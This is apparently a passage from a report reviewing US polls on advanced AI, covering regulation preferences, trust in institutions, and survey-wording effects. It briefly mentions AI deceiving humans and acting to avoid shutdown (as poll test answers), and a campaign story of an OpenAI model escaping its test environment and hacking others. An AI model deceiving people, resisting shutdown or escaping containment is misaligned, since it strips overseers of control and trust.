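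The Future of Life Institute's poll comes somewhat closer to the question of how to share the gains. Seventy percent of its respondents called faster economic growth a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Sixty-one percent called mass unemployment a good reason not to, and 63 percent said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power. Retraining alone may not satisfy people who object to concentrated wealth about as much as to unemployment, because it doesn't change who owns the AI. But people can object to concentrated wealth without supporting a tax or a public fund.

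We also cannot infer support for economic policies from the 77 or 80 percent who accept slower AI development. Accepting slower development means forgoing something people do not yet have, while a basic income or a large retraining programme needs money now. Support for these policies could fall once a survey question mentions the tax.

### What people want done about superhuman AI

Most of these questions concern AI in general, but the Future of Life Institute's poll asked about systems at or above the level of human experts. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, since it published its call to prohibit superintelligence in the same month as the results. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The firm describes all respondents as randomly selected, but a random draw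 from a panel is a probability sample only if the panel itself was recruited at random.

After reading the definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI, respondents said how each technology should be developed, if at all.

| How it should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is confirmed to be controllable and safe | 40% | about 34% |
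| Answers the analysts classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 34 percent who want scientific agreement on safety first comes from subtracting the 30 percent who said "never" from the 64 percent who gave either of the first two answers. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) makes this split easy to miss because, in one sentence, it describes the 64 percent as wanting scientific agreement on safety and only then mentions those who want no superhuman AI at all. The distinction matters for policy because proof of safety would satisfy the 34 percent but presumably not the 30 percent.

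Only 5 percent wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible. Roughly another 11 percent wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes, which is how AI companies already develop their systems. Support for carrying on as now is therefore still very low, but it is closer to 16 percent than to the 5 percent that the institute presents as the total support for the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

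Respondents also rated several approaches to regulation separately. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, about as many supported testing AI like pharmaceuticals before release, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause. Support for the pharmaceutical and software approaches therefore adds up to at least about 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of adults supported both, even though regulators have to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it and most software needs no approval. Many respondents probably wanted some kind of regulation without having a particular system in mind.

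People who knew more about AI were more cautious. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on which of 16 things AI could already do, and 72 percent of the high scorers wanted superhuman AI either never built or built only once safe, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. But the score may reflect alarm about AI as well as knowledge. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down, and people who are already alarmed about AI may be more likely to give them.

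Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel gave a much later date, 2037, for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks, which any expert-level system could presumably do. The description respondents read may have brought their dates forward by naming companies working on such AI, but few believed its suggestion that expert-level AI could soon lead to superhuman AI.

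The institute says that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, but earlier surveys contradict that. By 2019, Zhang and Dafoe had asked 2,000 Americans whether they supported high-level machine intelligence, and in 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 about AI of greater than human intelligence. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, written before the 2024 election, cites polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans wanted US policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the research organisation RAND that began six months before the institute's poll, though its results were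 published later. A safer claim would have been that the institute's survey was the first to define two levels of advanced AI and ask in detail about each.

Bryson Gillette returned to the subject a year later, surveying 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58 percent is not comparable with the earlier 64 percent, or with the 30 percent who had said "never", because the later survey covered voters instead of all adults and asked whether they opposed companies building such AI, without mentioning proof of safety. People who would accept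 superintelligence once it was safe could reasonably have answered that they were opposed.

### Who should be in charge

The Future of Life Institute asked people who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. Those who scored low on the knowledge test put the companies first.

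Americans have little faith in their politicians on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle it and 21 percent the Republican Party, while 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped. The Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. They describe the answers on AI regulation as relatively unpolarised, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was the smallest of the eight, but it was still 65 points. Americans seem to distrust both parties on AI but still divide along party lines when a question names two politicians.

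People are also torn about the federal government. Fifty-two percent of Annenberg's respondents wanted it to lead on regulation ahead of the states, but in the Fox News poll that Bevan describes, 63 percent lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly. An August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which Public Citizen also cites, had a similar gap. Eighty-two percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 percent would support a federal agency to do it.

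Sargent and colleagues studied this gap most closely. They surveyed RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the adult population by age, race, education and income. They first asked how important it was for some responsible body to oversee AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, and to monitor its safety. Seventy-eight percent answered 6 or higher out of 10, and 48 percent answered 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

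More than half of the people who picked a substantive option chose one of the two partnerships, even though 72 percent of the sample rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Worry about China did make people more likely to choose American institutions. Someone whose concern was 10 out of 10 had about twice the estimated odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person whose concern was 5. Their odds of choosing a multinational partnership were not significantly different.

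These answers suggest some openness to international control of AI, as does the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which international scientific organisations ranked first. But they don't show support for a treaty. A multinational partnership that runs a powerful system, with the United States as a leading member, would require much less of Americans than a treaty that let inspectors visit their data centres and banned large training runs.

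### No opinion, or nobody to trust

"None of the above" was the most common answer in the RAND survey. Its share must have exceeded 20 percent, because neither partnership was chosen more often and together they made up more than half of the remaining answers. Sargent and colleagues read it as a way of giving no opinion. It could also mean that people had considered the options and distrusted them all. If people had no opinion, a government might try to inform them about the available institutions, but if they distrusted those institutions, it would have to build one they could trust.

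The paper's statistical model offers a partial test. It estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing a given option over "none of the above", with other attitudes, age, income and sex held constant. Each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplies those odds by e^*b*, where *b* is the coefficient for that attitude and option. The coefficient for the importance of oversight is 0.208 for a multinational partnership, so raising the importance rating from 5 to 10 multiplies the odds of choosing a partnership by e^(5 × 0.208), or about 2.8.

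| Option chosen over "none of the above" | Change in odds when importance of oversight rises from 5 to 10 | Change in odds when importance of US leadership rises from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 2.8 | × 2.2 |
| US government | × 1.7 | × 3.2 |
| Public-private partnership | × 1.1 (not significant) | × 3.5 |
| Private firms | × 0.6 | × 2.4 |
| No oversight necessary | × 0.2 | × 3.8 |
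| Foreign government | × 0.2 | × 3.4 |

People with no opinion about AI should also have lukewarm views on related questions. The right-hand column fits this, since people who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose each of the other options over "none of the above". Men and people with higher incomes were also more likely to choose a partnership. In the Bryson Gillette poll, younger men and adults with higher incomes more often said they had a working knowledge of AI, so lack of knowledge may explain part of the pattern.

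The oversight column fits the paper's interpretation less well. Between private firms and "none of the above", the people who most wanted oversight leaned toward "none of the above". Indifference doesn't easily explain this, but people who trust companies may be unusually relaxed about oversight.

The coefficients also give a predicted probability for each answer. For a Generation Z woman with a household income under $25,000 who rates everything at 5, the predicted chance of answering "none of the above" is 59 percent. It falls only to 54 percent if she rates oversight at 10, but to 24 percent if she also rates US leadership and concern about China at 10. For a Generation X man with an income between $50,000 and $99,999, the same steps give 30, 21 and 8 percent. These figures are rough, and the model's estimates for rarely chosen options are shaky. But people's predicted chance of naming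 someone they trust rises much less with strong feelings about oversight than with strong feelings about geopolitics, which is odd if "none of the above" reflects only a lack of interest in the subject.

Other polls also include both people who have no opinion and people who distrust every option. One in five adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 31 percent among those who said they had no knowledge of AI, which looks like a lack of opinion. But it was also above average, at 26 percent, among those who scored highest on the knowledge test, who are better placed to have an opinion. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI at work, could well have answered "none of the above". She wants more regulation and doubts that the Democrats would do better than Trump. "Anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything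 for anyone but themselves," she told Ortutay and Sanders.

Some respondents may have had a third reason. RAND's first question was about overseeing powerful AI, and its second was about managing and operating it. Someone who thinks nobody should operate such systems could rate oversight 10 out of 10 and then have to choose "none of the above." Thirty percent of respondents told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should never be developed. If a similar share of RAND's sample held that view, they could account for much of the "none of the above" response by themselves.

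Lack of opinion probably explains many of the "none of the above" answers, but the authors are too confident that it explains all of them. They could test this further with their existing data by checking how many of the people who chose "none of the above" had rated oversight at 10. A new survey could separate the groups by offering "not sure", "I trust none of these" and "nobody should operate such systems" as different answers.

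## How people explain their views, and what they do to prepare

Researchers have to let people answer in their own words to learn what they have in mind, because a poll percentage doesn't show it. Most researchers who do this hear about the AI people already use, along with some fears about where AI is heading. There is much less evidence about what people do to prepare, and almost none of it concerns AGI.

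### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and sorted the answers into categories. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots or a specific chatbot brand. Eight percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Seven percent mentioned images and videos, and 6 percent mentioned generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Another 4 percent gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology.

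None of the categories that reached 3 percent resembles AGI, except possibly science fiction. A first association is only a rough guide, since someone who thinks of ChatGPT may also imagine a far more capable successor. But when a pollster asks, without defining "AI", whether it is moving too fast, many respondents are probably judging chatbots. Some of them will have little experience with chatbots, because 51 percent of adults don't use them.

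*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, examined how closely these mental pictures are related to people's opinions. On October 30, 2025, it repeated an Ipsos question with 500 US adults whose demographics matched the census. Half agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had a futuristic idea of AI unconnected to anything they used.

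Opinions differed most between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals and people who had also considered society.

| What respondents considered | Share of sample | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. The interviews can't show that, because they took place after people had answered. Someone who has just said that AI does more harm than good needs a reason, and job losses or surveillance are obvious ones to give. A better test would be to ask a random half of the sample to think about society before answering.

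The second group also contained only about 180 people. Disagreement led agreement by 8 points in that group, but the margin of error on that lead is about 12 points, so the group may be evenly split. The 31-point gap in agreement between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

Second Raven doesn't name the study's authors or explain how they sorted the interviews. It uses the result to explain why Pew found Americans gloomier than Ipsos did, but it never asked Pew's question about concern and excitement. It also doesn't explain why only 20 percent of its own sample disagreed with the statement, compared with 41 percent in the Ipsos survey.

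### What people raise themselves

In April 2026 YouGov let people choose the subject more freely. Its AI interviewer asked 1,184 American panel members what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions. Sixty-three percent talked about everyday uses of AI, 32 percent about corporate responsibility, 29 percent about work and the economy, and 20 percent about long-term existential risk. Those who raised existential risk mentioned it nearly six times each on average.

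A fifth of the participants brought up existential risk without a prompt, which suggests that some of the fear in polls isn't made up on the spot. But the participants had volunteered to discuss AI with an AI, and YouGov warns that they don't represent the country. The opening question may also have encouraged them to raise large themes. YouGov's existential risk category covers weapons and shifts of power as well as loss of control, so fewer than 20 percent may have had an AI takeover in mind.

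Many participants switched easily between talking about present and future AI. One woman over 55 said AI "is growing at a rate that it will start writing its own code", then added that it already was. Another expected patients to stop needing general practitioners soon. A man over 55 had used Gemini "as a kind of therapy" after his wife died. People like these extrapolate from a product they know, one task at a time, and may never have considered a single system that can do most intellectual work.

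Campaigners have found that this kind of extrapolation makes a persuasive story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which words they respond to well or badly. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turned to future catastrophes. The groups show what persuades people to support safety guardrails, which may be quite different from what they believed beforehand.

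### Hopes and fears chosen from a list

Anthropic (2026) instead gave people fixed lists in the first Anthropic Public Record. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17. Forty-eight percent picked curing diseases and 36 percent picked helping people with disabilities. They could also say they were worried about any number of 20 possible harms. The most common worries were job loss at 64 percent, cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56 percent, and misinformation at 52 percent.

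Respondents could choose only three hopes, but their worries had no such limit, so these figures don't show that fear of job loss outweighs hope for cures. Anthropic also counted as worried everyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher on a five-point scale, so the 64 percent includes mild as well as severe worry.

A list also suggests answers to people. In YouGov's interviews, only 29 percent brought up work and the economy. The samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but many people who tick "job loss" on a list would probably not have mentioned it themselves. They may also mean different things by it. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), Americans fear that AI will hollow out the meaning of work. A basic income would help people who fear losing their wages but do little for those worried about their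 sense of purpose.

Asking people for their top three choices hides other views they hold. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular hopes, though they clearly matter to people like the widower who talked to Gemini. When asked for the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 27 percent included slowing AI development, yet in other polls at least 60 percent say AI is moving too fast. Many people may want a slowdown but care more about making companies legally liable for harm, which 47 percent chose.

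The answers on dependency are harder to interpret. About a fifth of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that dependency is mostly an "anticipatory fear", but people can also worry about a harm they see in others. Educators were among the most worried occupational groups, and in Anthropic's separate interviews with Claude users they were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to say they had witnessed a decline in thinking skills. Worry may also keep some people from using AI much, so an outage would disrupt them less.

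Anthropic sells AI, so readers should consider who chose the questions as well as who collected the answers. It did publish some unwelcome results, including that only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Its explanations deserve more caution. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who never used AI. Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may build skills or reveal AI's limits, an explanation that suits a company that wants more users. But worried people may instead avoid AI, which could also explain the similar pattern in the Annenberg survey. The survey's huge sample gives it a margin of error of only 0.6 points but doesn't correct for a slanted list or an omitted question.

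### Whether people know the term AGI

Polls on whether the public recognises the term AGI are hard to find, and the best-known polls about AGI don't measure this. The Future of Life Institute describes its 2025 survey as covering systems "often referred to as" AGI and superintelligence, but respondents read about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI.

The nearest substitute is a question about another abbreviation. On April 7, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for. Thirty-four percent correctly answered "large language model," and 48 percent weren't sure. Only 41 percent of daily AI users got it right. Sixty percent of Generation Z answered correctly, compared with 18 percent of baby boomers.

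AGI may be better known, since it has been in the headlines. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, says the term's meaning has shifted since the days when only technical papers used it. Someone could have seen the term in the news many times and still be unable to say what it means.

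An older British poll gives some idea of what people would say. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, reported that 20 percent of UK adults thought human-level AI already existed. Half believed AI could not match human intelligence unless it had emotions. The usual definitions of AGI don't require emotions, so people who believe this may give a late date for AGI, or say it will never come, even if they expect AI to do most office work within a few years.

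Asking people to rate their own knowledge doesn't solve the problem. In March 2026, 45 percent told Quinnipiac University that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47 percent a year earlier. Bryson Gillette compared self-ratings with scores on its test of how much people know about what AI can already do. Forty-five percent of high scorers called their knowledge "basic", as did 35 percent of low scorers. People who considered themselves advanced or expert tended to share the low scorers' views on regulation. Yet many surveys assume that respondents are familiar with AI, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on a database of 189 public opinion surveys.

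To measure awareness properly, a survey should ask people whether they have heard of AGI, then have them define it in their own words before they see any definition. It should also ask about an invented term, because some people claim to have heard of any term they are shown. Suppose 50 percent say they have heard of AGI and 20 percent say they have heard of the invented term. If 20 percent of the people who haven't heard of AGI also say they have, the true share *r* satisfies *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 37.5 percent. The share who could give a reasonable definition would probably be smaller.

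### Worry about jobs, and what workers do about it

Researchers have rarely asked what people do about AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88 percent of the questions in their database were about knowledge and beliefs, and only 7 percent about behaviour. They warn that someone who supports a use of AI may not intend to use it, and that opposition may not affect how a person votes or lives.

One reason people may not prepare is that they expect AI to take other people's jobs. In the Center for Data Innovation's poll, 66 percent thought AI would probably increase unemployment, but only 24 percent expected their own job to disappear. More expected to oversee the AI or to work fewer hours. Worry among American workers has since risen. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent think technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points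 in a year. That is still less than half the 64 percent who expressed some worry about job loss in Anthropic's survey.

Young people have the most freedom to act on such worries, because many have not settled on a career. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that their concern is growing. Yet CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) finds that younger people are somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Neither result shows whether anyone has switched from programming to nursing. A student who did might also have been reacting to a poor job market or high tuition.

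Several other surveys measure attitudes related to preparation rather than what people do to prepare. Ipsos' *Accessible training and AI support drive career mobility* (2026) reports that Americans link career mobility and financial security to training and help with AI. In the 2024 British poll, 60 percent wanted the government and companies to offer retraining to "people like me". Both suggest that people would like training, but neither measures how many enrolled. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), conducted with the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, covers how prepared Americans feel for a future shaped by AI. People can feel prepared because they have done a lot to prepare or because they expect little to change.

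The best figures on how AI has already affected workers come from a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 about 3 percent lost a job because of AI, 6 percent moved into a role that AI had created, and 9 percent got a promotion linked to AI. The 3 percent is probably too low, because the poll left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another. The promotions suggest that learning to use AI can help workers advance, though some of those promoted may have learned the tools only after their employer introduced them.

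Using AI is the most common behaviour that might count as preparation. In YouGov's April survey, 48 percent of Americans used it at least weekly and 18 percent daily. (A heading in YouGov's article puts daily use at more than four in five, but 81 percent is the share who have ever used AI.) Much of this use has little to do with a career. For example, 19 percent had asked a chatbot for recipes. Using AI also doesn't mean people are ready for more autonomous systems. Fifty-six percent would not let an AI agent shop for them, and another 24 percent would insist on approving every purchase.

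### Joining a campaign

People can also prepare by pressing governments to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect such warnings with their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health, and support this with a message test on 1,063 people. But the test only measured reactions to messages, and many people who like a message will never attend a meeting or give money.

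Signatures are better evidence, because signing is something people have done. Even if all the early signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had been American, they would have made up only about one adult in 8,000. By contrast, 64 percent of respondents told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built. The gap shows that a poll is a poor measure of a movement's size, but it doesn't prove that the respondents' opinions were empty, since most of them had probably never heard of the statement.

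Signing the statement is at least directed at superintelligence, but other campaigns are harder to classify. Someone who opposes a local data centre may fear AGI, or may object only to the noise and the electricity bills.

### What would count as preparing for AGI

Many of the ways people prepare for today's AI would make less sense if they expected AGI. A marketing manager who takes a course in AI tools is assuming that employers will still need someone to use them. If AI could soon do most intellectual work at least as well as people, that skill might lose its value within a few years. Training as an electrician makes more sense for someone who expects AGI, but it also suits someone who just wants steady work.

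Savings are even harder to interpret. Expecting AGI could lead one person to save more in case they lose their job, and another to save less because they foresee great abundance or the end of the world. A rise in the national savings rate would therefore be almost no evidence of whether people expect AGI. Few workers have an obvious reason to act yet, since only 5 percent expect AI to be able to do most of their current job by 2030.

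Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years. They would first ask, without mentioning AI, what participants had changed in their work, studies or finances, and why. They would then define AGI and ask when participants expected it. With permission, they could check the answers against course enrolments, job records and bank data. The most useful comparison would be between people who had come to expect AGI sooner and similar people who had not.

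Suppose 12 percent of the first group began retraining and 9 percent of the second. Only the 3-point difference would be evidence that AGI expectations had an effect. Each group would need about 800 people just to bring the margin of error on that difference down to 3 points, so an ordinary poll of 1,000 would be too small. Britain's Office for National Statistics already has part of what such a study needs. Dreksler and colleagues describe its regular surveys, which include a question about what people have done to learn about AI, though that is only a small part of preparing for AGI.

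## How the wording and structure of a question change the answer

In a June 2026 survey reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82 percent of likely voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show that they control them. 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could quote any of these figures as the share of Americans who want to stop AI. Wording, question order and the alternatives offered can all change answers, especially when respondents have never thought about the subject.

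### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of non-attitudes in 1964. Researchers at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, but overall opinion barely changed. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random.

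In a simple version of his model, a share *s* of respondents always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and everyone else tosses a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers will switch sides between two interviews, so the share of all respondents who switch is (1 − *s*)/2. If 30 percent switch, *s* is 40 percent. Coin-tossers also pull poll results toward an even split. If only 40 percent of the public have a real opinion on a policy, and 70 percent of them support it, a poll will show 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 percent in support.

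Other researchers tested for non-attitudes by asking about things that do not exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which they had made up. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had one. Many of those who answered presumably guessed from the name what such a law would do.

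People who answer questions about AI already know that it exists, and the Annenberg re-interviews suggest that their views of its overall impact are fairly stable. But few respondents can have considered a ban on systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" before a pollster described it. Rethink Priorities similarly warned that some answers to its own April 2023 poll on pausing AI research might be "pseudo-opinions", because the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

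### The pull toward agreeing

When a question asks people without a view to agree or disagree, they tend to agree, which is known as acquiescence bias. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed and repeated an experiment on this by Seth Hill and Molly Roberts. In the original, respondents judged whether statements about the 2016 election were true. Each person was randomly assigned to read either a claim or its opposite, for example that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not. The two groups should have held the same beliefs, but the share who accepted a claim was, on average, about 15 points higher when accepting it meant answering "true" than when it meant answering "false".

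Asking both versions lets researchers correct for the bias. Let *t* be the share who really believe a claim and *b* the pull toward agreement, assumed to be equally strong in both versions. Then the share who agree with the claim is *t* + *b*, and the share who reject its opposite is *t* − *b*. The average of the two is *t*, and half the gap between them is *b*. If 60 percent agree with a claim and 48 percent reject its opposite, the corrected figure is 54 percent and the pull is 6 points.

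The pull toward agreeing depends heavily on who takes the survey. In August 2025, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,193 people from Cint, the online marketplace that had bought the original survey platform, and 3,036 people from a better panel run by Bovitz. The gap was 12 points on Cint and 5 on Bovitz. People on Cint who claimed a postgraduate degree were the most likely to agree, which contradicts decades of research, while education made no difference on Bovitz. The researchers concluded that careless and dishonest respondents had caused the odd result, and that attention checks alone do not remove them.

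The AI Policy Institute also recruited its respondents through Cint. Its three highest results all came from agree-or-disagree statements. Eighty-six percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 84 percent wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 percent opposed building AI smarter than humans before companies can control it. If the pull toward agreeing was as strong as in the Cint replication, each figure is about 6 points too high, which would still leave between 76 and 80 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because respondents in the replication judged old news stories rather than giving opinions on AI. The institute did not include reversed statements, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, so its data can't be used to measure the bias.

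The statement about Congress also combines two claims: that there is "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. Someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to look into it has no good answer. Other statements are so mild that hardly anyone could object. In a 2023 survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, 92 percent of respondents agreed that AI needs careful management, but this shows little about which rules they want.

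Careless respondents can also create false differences between groups. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June poll, says that half of voters under 35 preferred required government review of AI models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Young voters may really be more divided, or young panellists may click at random more often, which would pull their results toward an even split whatever they believed. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and it reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023, but neither fact rules out careless answers being more common in one age group.

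### One-sided wording and the six-month pause

In March 2023 more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of certain large AI systems. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about it on April 3. The question mentioned the number of signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no arguments against a pause. Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, though critics objected that the wording had pushed people toward support.

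YouGov tested the objection a few days later. It randomly split 1,000 adult citizens into three groups and gave each a different wording. The first wording left out the letter and any arguments, the second repeated the original question, and the third added critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults its own version of the question, which referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand and added a short opposing view from other technology leaders.

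| Survey | Wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | Signatories' fears only | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | No letter, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Signatories' fears only | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Signatories' fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | "Some" leaders and an opposing view | 51% | 25% | 67% |

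(Rethink Priorities gives YouGov's lowest figure as 58 percent, where YouGov's own article has 57.)

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but its test was too small to reliably detect a real effect of 5 points. Each group had about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around 8 points.

The same question got 69 percent on April 3 and 61 percent the following week, a larger change than any between the three wordings. YouGov notes that the first poll came soon after the letter. The surveys also differed in who could take part and which questions came first. Any of these differences could have affected the results more than the missing counterargument did.

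Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support it found. Its answer options probably contributed too, since 20% of its respondents said they were neutral, whereas YouGov offered only support, opposition and "not sure". Rethink Priorities still has the lowest support in the last column of the table, which excludes everyone who did not take a side, so the neutral option can't explain the whole difference. The two organisations also used different panels, so subtracting 51 from 60 does not isolate the effect of wording.

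### Earlier questions and longer lists

The classic experiment on question order dates from 1948. Interviewers asked Americans whether Communist reporters from other countries should be allowed to work in the United States. A little over a third said yes when this question came first, but nearly three-quarters did when interviewers had just asked whether Russia should let American reporters in. People who had demanded access for their own side's reporters felt bound to grant the same to the other side's.

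YouGov informally checked the effect of question order in its second April 2023 poll. In the first poll, people answered the pause question, which mentioned the "profound risks" of AI, before saying how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In the second, the pause question came later and AI was one of nine possible causes of extinction. Forty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned both times. This is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

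The same poll shows more clearly how an earlier question or a list can affect answers. Near the start, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were concerned. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons ought to be worried about extinction, so at least 23 percent of respondents gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause evidently makes the danger easier to imagine.

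Fewer people name AI when they have to pick one threat from a list. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Time limits also lower the figures. YouGov gave no date and found that 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 9 percent thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 percent within fifty. Using real survey results, a newspaper could report anything from 4 to 46 percent as the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI that April.

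Pollsters can reduce order effects by varying the order of the answer choices. When Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 how AI would affect jobs over 20 years, it rotated "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" so that neither always came first. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in August 2024.

Pew also notes when it changes a question. Its question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI was worded differently in 2021, but the change can't explain the later jump in concern. The share more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021. Under the later wording, it was 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent by August 2023.

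### Middle options and "not sure"

The widest gap between two polls on the same subject is over whether AI will do more good than harm. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 adults whether AI would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts, and only 9 percent expected more good. Three months later, Rethink Priorities offered finer grades of good and harm, and 48 percent expected more good. Someone who is mildly optimistic can say so on the finer scale but may choose "equal" when given only three answers. In Monmouth's poll, 46 percent chose "equal", while 19 percent gave Rethink Priorities a neutral answer.

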